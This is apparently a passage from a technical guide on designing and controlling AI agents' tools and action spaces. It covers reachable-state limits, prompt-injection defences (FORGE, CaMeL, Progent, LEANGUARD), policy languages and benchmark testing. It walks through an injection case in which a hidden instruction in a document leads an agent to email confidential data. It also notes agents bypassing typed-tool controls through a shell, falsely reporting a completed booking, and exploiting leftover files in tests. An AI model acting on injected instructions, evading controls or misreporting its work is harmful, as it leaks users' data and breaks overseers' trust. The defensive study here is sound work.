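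Nine experienced players tried the game. Six thought the judge's rejections were mostly legitimate, but six found the checks fairly easy to get around. Six noticed mismatches between the narration and the map, so storing facts in code doesn't guarantee that a model will describe them correctly. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, were small or old, and newer ones would probably do better. A designer can also reduce mismatches by having the code apply the action first and then giving the narrator the actual result.

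Where a model has to track the state itself, Liu and colleagues recommend that the harness supply the complete current state at every step. Their own results show that this isn't enough, because the models made most of their mistakes even when they had the state and the tool's code. Training helped only a little. A four-billion-parameter model they trained for the task predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven larger models. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning on text games and found a much smaller improvement for actions that changed the state than for those that didn't. If a tool's code exists, running it is better than having a model predict the result.

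Another model could restate each attempt in plain words before the judge reads it, to make the judge less lenient. The results for plain wording suggest that this would help, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

A game master, like a coded legality check, needs testing on attempts with known outcomes. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a useful way to score this test, measuring separately whether the model and the real environment agree that an action takes effect and whether they reveal the same objects. A game master needs stricter rules if it accepts impossible moves, and a more complete record of the state if it invents objects.

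How much a designer should leave to the model depends on the simulation's purpose. In *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025) distinguish between comparing AI systems, telling a good story and modelling real social processes, and argue that one scenario can't serve all three equally well. A storyteller may welcome a game master that bends the rules to allow a dramatic escape, but in a comparison of two agents the same ruling would give one an unfair advantage.

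## Controlling an agent through its action space

An agent's *controllability* is how far an operator can limit, foresee, interrupt and reverse what it does. An agent can be controllable in some of these respects but not others. If a simulator saves its state after every step, an operator can reverse any of the agent's actions, even one they couldn't foresee. The effect of a call to `ship_order` is easy to foresee from the call's name and argument, but hard to reverse once a real lorry has left.

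### What removing an action guarantees

Let $R_A(s)$ be the set of states that an agent can reach from state $s$ with the action space $A$. If the operator removes some actions and leaves a smaller set $A'$, then

$$A' \subseteq A \;\Rightarrow\; R_{A'}(s) \subseteq R_A(s).$$

Every sequence of actions from $A'$ is also a sequence from $A$, so it can only lead to states that the agent could already reach. This holds as long as the rules of the environment stay the same and nobody else in it behaves differently. It doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model is confused or following an attacker's instructions.

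The argument covers only what can happen, not how often it happens. Removing `count_stock` doesn't change which states are reachable, because the operation changes nothing. But without it, the agent would have to guess where the goods are and would probably make more mistakes.

Removing an action can also leave the reachable states unchanged if the remaining actions can reproduce its effect. For example, an agent with a shell may be able to mark an order as shipped by editing the warehouse's files, even after the operator removes `ship_order`. It could also do this with a Python interpreter that has the same access, or a browser logged in to the warehouse's administration page. Zhu and Cai warn about this problem in agents that use typed tools where they exist and a mouse and keyboard elsewhere. Unless the same rules apply to both, the agent can use the mouse and keyboard to bypass the controls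 on the typed tools.

Shells are also a problem for software that checks each call. The system in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), tested on two benchmarks, compares every tool call with a formal policy before the call runs. It blocks any tool whose effect it can't model, including general shell commands, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped in one set of simulated attacks. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system instead of at the tool call. It also keeps a record of the session, so it can enforce rules about order, such as running the tests before saving a change to a project.

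### Harmless tools that combine into a harmful one

An agent with two sets of tools can sometimes reach states that it could not reach with either set alone. Suppose the warehouse agent has `read_customer`, which returns a customer's details, and `send_message`, which writes to anyone. With `read_customer` alone, the agent can bring a home address into its context but can't send it, and with `send_message` alone, it can send only what it already knows. With both, it can look up the address and send it to a stranger. An operator who approves tools one at a time will miss this risk.

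Such leaks can start with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, give the example of a user who asks for an emailed summary of a supplier's document:

1. The agent reads the document, which contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address.
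2. It reads a confidential internal file.
3. It tries to email the contents to the attacker.

Reading files and sending email are both ordinary parts of the agent's job, so a check on the tool's name would find nothing wrong. The researchers' monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph of which earlier events may have influenced each action. It blocks the email with a rule in Datalog, a logical query language:

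```text
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule denies an action that sends something outside if the action depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. Other rules pass the "untrusted" and "sensitive" labels along the graph, so an email based on a summary of an untrusted document also counts as depending on untrusted text.

This kind of tracking can block too much because it follows what may have influenced an email, not what the email contains. Once the agent has read both files, the rule would also block a message to an outside address that said only "done". Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injected instructions. They report that FORGE was about as secure as an existing information-flow tracking method and preserved substantially more of the agent's ability to complete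 tasks.

CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It derives the plan from the user's request alone and writes it as a program in a restricted subset of Python. A plan for shipping an order might look like this:

```python
order = get_order(17)
customer = read_customer(order.customer_id)
ship_order(order.id)
send_message(to=customer.email, text="Your order is on its way.")
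```

An instruction hidden in the order's delivery notes ends up in the variable `order` and can't add a fifth line. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL also checks each call against the origin of its data. The warehouse could therefore let the agent send a customer's address to the delivery company but not include it in a message to anyone else.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) objects that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design and affects how well it completes tasks. Planning in advance also works badly for some requests. If a user asks the agent to do whatever is on a colleague's list, the necessary steps are in text that CaMeL doesn't trust. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that even restricted Python is hard to analyse before it runs, and recommends a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

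### Seven controls on a shipment

A designer who has to offer `ship_order` can still make it easier to control. The table applies seven common devices to it.

| Device | In the warehouse | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| separate read and write tools | `preview_shipment` shows the contents and address, and only `ship_order` changes anything | an agent with read access alone can't finish the job |
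| bounded arguments | the order must be paid for and worth less than £500 | an agent can add up many small actions |
| permissions per task | an agent asked to ship order 17 can't ship any other | someone or something has to write the permission |
| approval | a person confirms the contents and address first | people stop reading frequent requests |
| staged changes | `stage_shipment` reserves the goods, `commit_shipment` sends them and `cancel_shipment` releases them | cancelling works only before the goods leave |
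| stopping or asking | `ask_manager` and `stop` end the attempt without shipping anything | the model has to recognise that it needs help |
| logs in domain terms | "Agent 3 shipped order 17 to Leeds. Ana approved it at 13:40." | a log records a mistake after it has happened |

**Separating read tools from write tools** lets the harness focus its checks on calls that change something. It also lets an operator run an agent in read-only mode, which Sankar and colleagues tested on DTap, a benchmark of simulated attacks on agents. Attacks through direct instructions succeeded 57.9% of the time without LEANGUARD and 5.9% with a read-only policy. But the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because most of them required changes. In the telecom domain, where few legitimate tasks required changes, their success rate stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from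 55.1% to 2.4%.

**Bounded arguments** need a limit on the running total as well as on each call. An agent limited to £500 per order could still ship a hundred orders worth £499 each, so the warehouse should also limit the total per day. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, so a request to spend 70 more breaks the rule, although 70 alone would be under the limit. Their software can search for a nearby alternative that the policy allows, such as spending 40, and prove that it is allowed. In a replay of earlier runs, it found an alternative for 88 of 252 calls that the policy had refused because of their arguments. No agent has yet received these alternatives during a task, and a smaller amount helps only if the user would accept it.

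**Approval** must apply to one exact action. In LEANGUARD, a confirmation covers specific arguments in a specific database state and works only once. If the delivery address changes after Ana approves order 17, the agent must ask again. Zhu and Cai warn that people get used to approval requests and may accept whatever the agent recommends, and that asking before every action removes the benefit of delegating. The warehouse should therefore require approval for `commit_shipment`, which can't be undone, but not for counting or moving stock.

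**Staged changes** let the operator interrupt after the agent proposes a change but before it takes effect. A single `ship_order` call can't be interrupted partway, because the harness can stop an agent only before or after a native action. However, staging requires extra calls, which are hard for weaker models: they failed most requests under the transaction protocols described earlier. A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by letting the agent make one call and having the harness stage and commit the change.

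The harness also has to handle lost replies. LEANGUARD records a call before running it, and if the result never arrives, it keeps the record and doesn't retry automatically. An order with an unknown outcome would stay reserved until someone checked it, so the agent could not ship it twice.

**Stopping or asking** should be a normal action with a defined result. Nowaczyk describes a safe halt in which the system changes nothing, gives a short explanation and passes the case to a person. The harness should also be able to trigger the halt, for example when a run exceeds its budget, because a model that has misunderstood its task may not stop on its own.

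**Logs in domain terms** help with all four parts of controllability. A manager can understand "shipped order 17 to Leeds" without knowing how the database works, but would learn little from just a shell command that edits line 412 of a file. Nowaczyk also recommends making the log structured enough to replay a run. The log then shows which shipment to reverse and which earlier observation led to that shipment.

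### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

An operator can write "never ship an unpaid order" in the prompt, or program `ship_order` to reject unpaid orders. The prompt only makes the model less likely to attempt the shipment, whereas the check blocks it if the model tries. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of breaking the prompt's rule on each unpaid order, independently of the others. Over 100 unpaid orders, the probability of at least one wrong shipment is $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ with the prompt alone and zero with a correct check.

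In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined how many of 126 requirements code could enforce. The requirements came from τ²-bench's airline tasks, CAR-bench, which tests in-car assistants, and MedAgentBench, which simulates medical records. They judged 93 (74%) enforceable, and 88 of those needed only simple methods, mostly checks on a call's arguments. The other 33 concerned matters such as tone, invented information, or whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation. The proportion for real companies could differ, since language models wrote the requirements for MedAgentBench.

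The researchers then ran agents with the full policy in the prompt, with and without checks in code.

| Benchmark and model | Runs that broke a rule, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt only | Tasks completed, prompt and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-bench airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

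No run with the checks broke a rule, as expected, because the same checks defined what counted as a violation. It is more informative that agents completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant, but those on τ²-bench, which had only 50 tasks, could be due to chance.

Blocking actions that break policy can help an agent finish its work. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, explains this by how τ²-bench scores tasks. An agent that cancels a ticket against the airline's rules leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task. If a check blocks the cancellation, the agent gets another chance. In the study's airline tasks, the rate of succeeding five times in a row, divided by the single-attempt success rate, rose from 0.51 to 0.67 with the checks. In the retail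 tasks, every estimate was slightly lower with the checks, but none of the differences was significant.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that the original retail tools contain 32 policy checks and the airline tools only 18. An audit found exploitable gaps in the airline policy but none in the retail policy. The airline's rules are also more complicated, so comparing the two domains can't show which difference matters. Still, added checks would plausibly help most where the original tools enforce the fewest rules.

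Sankar and colleagues found that agents completed slightly fewer tasks under a policy of 45 rules written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. They tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on all 278 τ²-bench tasks in retail, airline and telecom.

| | No check | Check, bare refusal | Check, refusal with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbidden calls that ran and changed the state | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
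| tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| refused actions later carried out properly | | 34 | 48 |

The drop was statistically significant with a bare refusal but not with a reason and hint. Explaining a refusal is therefore worthwhile, though agents still recovered from only 9.1% of refused actions. The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 28 of 1,390 runs, or 2%, far below the rates in the previous table, but the two studies used different models and tasks. Hong and colleagues also counted every run with a call that a check would have blocked, even if the call changed nothing.

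Checks can also block a necessary action because the agent tries it too early. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) added a check to τ²-bench's airline tools, which, according to the benchmark's policy document, don't enforce the cancellation rules. In one task, the agent had to upgrade a basic-economy ticket and then change the flights. It tried to change the flights first, and the check blocked it. A useful error message would have told it to upgrade the ticket first.

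A trained model can enforce some rules that are difficult to program. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether calls to permitted tools broke a policy. Compared with putting the policy in the agent's prompt, the model reduced successful attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer legitimate calls. Some attacks still succeeded, so an operator should use such a model only for rules that code can't check.

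### Languages for permissions and rules

Separate checks in every tool become hard to maintain as rules change. Several systems therefore write the rules in a small dedicated language, and the harness applies them before each tool call.

#### Progent: permissions for one task

Shi and colleagues designed Progent to give an agent only the permissions that its current task requires. For a request to ship order 17, the permissions could be:

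```text
allow count_stock when { true }
allow ship_order when { order_id == 17 }
```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. As the agent works, the model can propose changes. A solver, a program that decides questions of logic, then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they allow none, Progent accepts the change automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval. The calls allowed after an automatic change are therefore a subset of those allowed before it, so by the argument about reachable states, the change can't give the agent access to new states.

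On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. However, every expansion of the rules was approved automatically in these tests, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show that GPT-4o wrote good permissions, but they don't measure the benefit of the approval step. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo permissions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of changes needed approval, which suggests that such a review would be manageable.

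Progent can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. If the task is to buy packing tape, a supplier could use its website to persuade the agent to choose an overpriced brand, and every call would be permitted.

#### AgentSpec: what to do when a rule applies

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. This one asks a person to look at expensive shipments:

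```text
rule @inspect_expensive_shipment
trigger
    ship_order
check
    order_value_above(500)
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

An AgentSpec rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or have the model reconsider. AgentSpec was tested in a simulated home with instructions such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

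The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same hazards, so the perfect result is little evidence of how the rules would handle hazards that nobody has thought of. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, 96% of the cases its rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules missed 29% of the dangerous cases.

*Sapien* (2026) controls the sequence of an agent's calls, which rules about a single call can't do. It defines complete sequences of calls, and permits a call only if the resulting sequence could still become one of them. A warehouse could use this to require that an agent first count the stock, then pack an order, and then ship that same order.

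#### LogicGuard: rules that a model learns from mistakes

Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, use *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. One model chooses actions. A second model, the critic, reads the records of finished runs and writes rules to prevent the mistakes it finds. For example, the following rule stops an agent in Minecraft from making a second wooden pickaxe:

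$$G(\text{has wooden pickaxe} \Rightarrow X(\neg\,\text{craft wooden pickaxe})).$$

$G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step". Software converts the rules into a state machine, which tests each action before it runs. If an action breaks a rule, the first model has to choose another.

With LogicGuard, the completion rate on 100 simulated household tasks rose from 47% to 72%. The critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. LogicGuard was also tested in Minecraft with two different planners, but with only five runs in each condition. Agents with either planner obtained a diamond in every run with LogicGuard. Without it, one planner succeeded in four runs and the other in none. For the better planner, the share of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%.

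These results show that rules can make an agent more competent, which is different from giving an operator control over it. LogicGuard drops a rule if the agent tries to break it too many times, in case the rule is too strict. This is reasonable for a rule about spare pickaxes, but it would eventually let a persistent agent ship unpaid orders despite a rule against it, so an operator's own rules need to be exempt.

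### Narrow tools or flexible code

Narrow tools are easier to inspect because each call has a known meaning. Hong and colleagues compared two interfaces to the same medical records, one with general tools for reading and sending web data and one with eight narrow tools. The narrow tools reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 39% to 23%, but also reduced task completion from 64% to 59%. Adding checks to the narrow tools eliminated violations and raised completion to 67%. When users deliberately tried to make the agent break a rule, it did so in 78% of runs with the general tools and 62% with the narrow ones. Narrow tools therefore helped mainly because their calls could be checked precisely.

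Narrow tools also prevent legitimate work that their designer didn't anticipate. In the simulated company described earlier, agents with 60 typed tools scored more than 20 points below agents with a shell. Forbidding the shell there makes the agent much less useful.

Programs are a possible compromise if they can affect the environment only through tool calls. An operator may not be able to predict what a long program will do, but can still limit it, because the harness can check each call as the program makes it. The program then can't reach any state that the same checked calls couldn't reach one at a time. Where an operator needs to foresee an action, such as a shipment, the harness can accept it only as a separate call, as described earlier.

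### Limits outside the simulator

The argument about reachable states applies equally to a real warehouse, but its assumptions are harder to satisfy there. The designer of a simulator knows every way an agent can change the state. An agent in a real warehouse may find a forgotten password or an unprotected web service, or get a person to act for it. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people through a programming interface. A study they cite traced 99 of 303 jobs on the site to automated channels and found that some of the advertised jobs involved getting around identity checks. An agent that can send messages and make payments may therefore have a much larger action space than its list of tools suggests.

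A check also depends on correct information. The simulated `ship_order` reads the payment status from the same state that determines the outcome, but a real one reads a database that may be hours out of date, so it can approve an order whose payment has since been reversed. Sankar and colleagues state that their proofs apply only if the system reports its state faithfully and every important call goes through the check.

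Simulations test approval and undo less well than other controls. In the τ²-bench experiments with LEANGUARD, a language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen, so the results don't show whether a tired employee would notice a wrong address. Resetting a simulator restores everything, whereas `cancel_shipment` can release reserved goods but can't undo a message the customer has already read.

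Controls on actions don't cover what an agent says. LEANGUARD had much less effect on attacks that did harm through the agent's reply, such as by giving a customer false information. In customer service and travel, it reduced the success rate of these attacks from 41.0% to 30.2% of runs.

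## Testing and revising an action space

The best interface often depends on the model that uses it, as the experiment by Liu and colleagues showed. Published results can suggest which interfaces to try, but a designer still has to test them with the model that will use them.

### A test procedure

Suppose that the warehouse's designer wants to compare two tool schemas. The test has six steps:

1. Collect tasks, each with a starting state and a goal, and set some aside.
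2. Solve every task through both schemas with a reference solution, a series of calls known to work.
3. Run the same model on the same tasks under both schemas, several times per task, and reset the simulator before each attempt.
4. Score the final state of the warehouse instead of the agent's account of it.
5. Read the transcripts of failed attempts and revise the tools.
6. Score the revised tools on the tasks set aside.

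Test tasks should let the agent choose which calls to make. "Make room for Friday's delivery" tests an interface better than an instruction that lists the item, both shelves and the quantity. In Liu and colleagues' study, about 100 requests from the real task set predicted the ranking of schemas fairly well.

A reference solution shows that the interface permits the task and that the scoring code accepts a correct result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends one for every task. It also warns that a task is usually broken if a strong model fails it on all of many attempts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends automating the solutions, which lets a designer rerun them after each change to the tools.

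Scoring the final state matters because an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The scoring code should accept every state that counts as success and check that the agent hasn't changed anything it should have left alone. For the lamp task, it should confirm that shelf 7 holds five lamps and that no other goods have moved. It should not require a particular series of calls, because agents often find valid solutions that the designer didn't expect.

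A test can also be too easy to pass. In some airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-bench, the customer asks for changes that the airline's rules forbid, so the correct final state is an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Running a do-nothing agent first would expose this problem in any simulator.

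Reading transcripts helps show whether the agent or the test caused a failure. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher found that the scoring code rejected 96.12 where the answer key had 96.124991, and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After corrections and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Transcripts can also reveal undeserved successes. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by reading files left over from earlier attempts.

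Small differences between schemas may be due to chance. Suppose that two equally good schemas each face a different random sample of 100 tasks, with one attempt per task and a true success rate of 80%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.057,$$

so almost a third of such comparisons would show a gap of six points or more. Using the same tasks for both schemas reduces this error, because hard tasks then count equally against both, and repeating each task reduces it further.

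### Succeeding every time

Repeated runs also show whether an agent is reliable. In Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer, so the conversation differs between attempts, but each task has only one correct final database. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If the agent attempts each task $n$ times and succeeds $c$ times, the estimate is

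$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$ attempts, that contain only successes. A similar measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

Suppose an agent attempts each of ten warehouse tasks ten times. With interface A, it always completes eight of the tasks and never completes the other two. With interface B, it completes each task in eight of its ten attempts.

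| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| average success | 80% | 80% |
| all of 3 attempts succeed | 80% | 47% |
| all of 5 attempts succeed | 80% | 22% |
| at least 1 of 3 attempts succeeds | 80% | 100% |

For interface B, 56 of the 120 ways to choose three of ten attempts contain only successes, which gives 47%. Interface B is better if the harness can detect a failure, restore the warehouse and try again. Interface A is better if nobody checks the results and the operator keeps the two impossible tasks away from the agent.

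The two interfaces probably need different repairs as well. Interface A may lack an operation or some information that the two failed tasks require. Interface B permits every task, so the designer should look for something that sometimes misleads the agent, such as two tools with similar descriptions.

GPT-4o completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in 2024, but its pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight attempts, was only about 25%. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8 \approx 2\%$. So the agent must have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which the average doesn't show.

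Newer models succeed more often but are not much more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They measured consistency on a task with success rate $p$ as $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always or never succeeds and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low in every model. The measure needs to appear alongside the success rate, because an agent that always fails also scores 1.

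In the same study, Rabanser and colleagues renamed tool parameters and changed data formats, and most models did almost as well as before. Liu and colleagues found large effects, but the two results may not conflict, because Rabanser and colleagues did not merge tools or spread an action over several calls. A test that changes only names and formats could therefore miss the most harmful differences between schemas. Errors in the tasks can also distort the results. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

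### Letting a model revise the tools

Anthropic has a model do much of the revision. Each test agent receives one task and the tools, and writes its reasoning and feedback before each call. Engineers record accuracy, running time, tool calls, tokens and errors. They then paste the transcripts into Claude Code, which finds problems and rewrites the tools. Claude Code can revise many tools at once and keep their descriptions consistent with their code.

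The transcripts matter more than the agents' feedback, because agents don't always mention what confused them. Many redundant calls may mean each result contains too little, while many invalid arguments suggest that the tool's description is unclear. When Anthropic launched its web search tool, the engineers noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to its searches and corrected this by changing the tool's description.

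Anthropic's revised tools did better than earlier versions written by its researchers or by Claude, when tested on tasks not used in the revision. The tasks came from Anthropic's internal workspaces and used real projects, documents and messages, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Claude both used and rewrote the tools, so the gains may be smaller for other models.

A revision can also remove something. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit. Engineers added resets that cleared the context, but Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so the resets became useless. A designer who changes the model should therefore repeat the test and include versions without the older aids.

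### Automatic rewriting of descriptions

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SynWorld*, automate the revision with invented tasks:

1. A model picks tools that work together and writes two or three scenarios for each group, with a background and a goal. Software discards scenarios that are too similar to earlier ones.
2. An agent attempts the scenarios using the current tool descriptions and a workflow, which is general written advice on how to approach a task.
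3. A model reads the attempts and the history of earlier edits, including the score before and after each edit. It then revises the descriptions and the workflow.
4. As in *AutoHarness*, a tree search chooses which version to revise next, here with a method called Monte Carlo tree search.

On ToolBench, a benchmark built from thousands of real web services, the method raised GPT-4 Turbo's pass rate from 50.7% to 59.3%. A simpler method of repeated self-criticism reached 56.8%. Revising only the workflow gave 53.2%, while revising only the descriptions gave 56.3%, which was most of the gain. Improvement slowed after about ten rounds, and scores sometimes fell slightly.

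SynWorld requires practice with each new set of tools. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, instead trained a four-billion-parameter model, Trace-Free+, to write better descriptions for new tools without any record of their use. Early in training, many examples included a summary of successful and failed calls. More of the later examples contained only the original description and schema, so the model had to learn what call records usually show.

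In one example, an agent searched for the publication year of Newton's law of gravitation by entering "Law of Universal Gravitation". The service required the full title of the work, but the tool's original description didn't mention this. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 completed every step of a request when given each of three kinds of tool description.

| Test | Original | Rewritten from general guidelines | Trace-Free+ |
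|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| TMDB, a film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

General guidelines alone produced much of the gain on three of the four tests. The test ran the correct tool after each step even when the agent had chosen another, so mistakes didn't affect later steps the way they would in ordinary use. On BFCL, the new descriptions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by up to 2.4 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by up to 1.4.

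Guo and colleagues warn that the model may invent restrictions, which could block useful actions as an overly strict legality checker does. A designer can test for both faults with sample calls that should succeed.

A single rewrite of a model-written skill description may be enough. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, tested this on a Microsoft workplace assistant with nine skills and 372 test requests. They replaced one skill's description at a time and measured the F1 of the assistant's choice of skills. Hand-tuned descriptions scored 79.4%. A model's first drafts averaged 78.4%, and one rewrite based on routing errors raised this to 79.2%. Up to ten rounds of rewriting gave the same score. The gain from rewriting was about as large as the variation between runs, so the main benefit of automating the work was speed. For the one skill they timed, it took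 3.8 minutes instead of 120.

Rewriting tool descriptions helped more on ToolBench when the agent had to search about 16,000 tools. One rewrite raised F1 by 4.5 points there, and thirty rounds raised it by 5.1. But descriptions tuned for a short, fixed list gave only small gains when the agent had to search, so a designer should test descriptions with the loading method the agent will use.

No description can distinguish two tools that do the same job. Zhou and colleagues found that rewriting the descriptions of such tools raises scores on the requests used for the rewriting, but scores on new requests are much lower. A large gap between the two scores suggests the designer should redefine the tools themselves.

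### Having a model design the actions

All these methods leave the native actions unchanged. Models can also write new parts of an interface, such as the legality checkers and drawing libraries described earlier, or design an entire action space.

In *Designing Observation and Action Models for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) have a language model decide what an agent observes and which actions it can take. The agent, which is not itself a language model, then learns to act through this interface by reinforcement learning. The designs vary in quality, so the system, LOAM, has several compete and shifts computing resources towards the most promising during training. On the simulated robot tasks of HumanoidBench and Isaac Lab, agents with LOAM's designs learned faster and reached better final performance than agents with hand-made designs. These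 comparisons change observations and actions together, so they don't measure the benefit of the actions alone.

*Agent^2* (2025), which automates similar design work, connects new actions to an existing simulator by prompting a model to write an `ActionWrapper`, a function that translates each new action into the environment's original actions. A robot's designer could use such a function to turn a single "step length" into settings for several joints.

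Some systems change the reward too. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) search for observations and rewards together in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*. A designer who does this needs a separate, fixed measure of success, because scores under different rewards aren't comparable.

### Pokémon with unequal tools

Comparing models requires the same care as comparing interfaces. In spring 2025, Claude and Gemini each played a first-generation *Pokémon* game in public, and *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* points out that they had different harnesses. Both models were poor at reading the game's screen, but Gemini's harness supplied more detailed text labels and a map in text form. Gemini seemed far ahead, with about 68,000 actions in its run compared with Claude's 215,000, but the harnesses may account for some of that difference.

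According to the technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini also received data from the game's memory and had two tools, one for finding routes and one for solving boulder puzzles. Each tool was another instance of Gemini with its own prompt. A further instance criticised the player's decisions every 25 turns. David Hershey, who built Claude's harness, deliberately did not optimise it to maximise Claude's chance of winning. The difference in progress therefore can't show which model played better.

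The effect of a single tool is also hard to isolate. *Research Notes*, an account of running several models on *Pokémon Red*, describes a tool for labelling places on the map. The tool stopped the model from forgetting that it had already found the Pokémon Center, but the overall benefit was small. The model also needed forceful instructions to use the tool, so the prompt changed along with the action space.

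Other comparisons kept more of the setup fixed. Google ran different Gemini models in the same harness and found large differences in progress. Anthropic compared two Claude models that could save notes in files. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files and was still in the second town, while Opus 4.6 had 10 files and three gym badges.

*SpeedrunBench* (2026) measures how many frames a model takes to earn the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*. Opus 5 needed 160,021, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140, compared with about 40,435 for the human record. A test that only recorded whether a model earned the badge would have rated these three equal. Kimi K3 never earned it, but unlike the other three, it could not process images, so its failure may partly reflect what it could observe.

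A comparison between models with unequal harnesses can still support a conclusion if the model with less help does at least as well. In 2026, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in just over 50 hours using only the screen image, while GPT-5.5 took about an hour longer with a much more elaborate harness. Fable was therefore probably the better player, although a single run of each is weak evidence.

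Even a shared harness may suit one model better than another. Running each model several times in both harnesses would be a stronger test. If the same model leads in both, its advantage probably doesn't depend on which of the two toolsets it uses.
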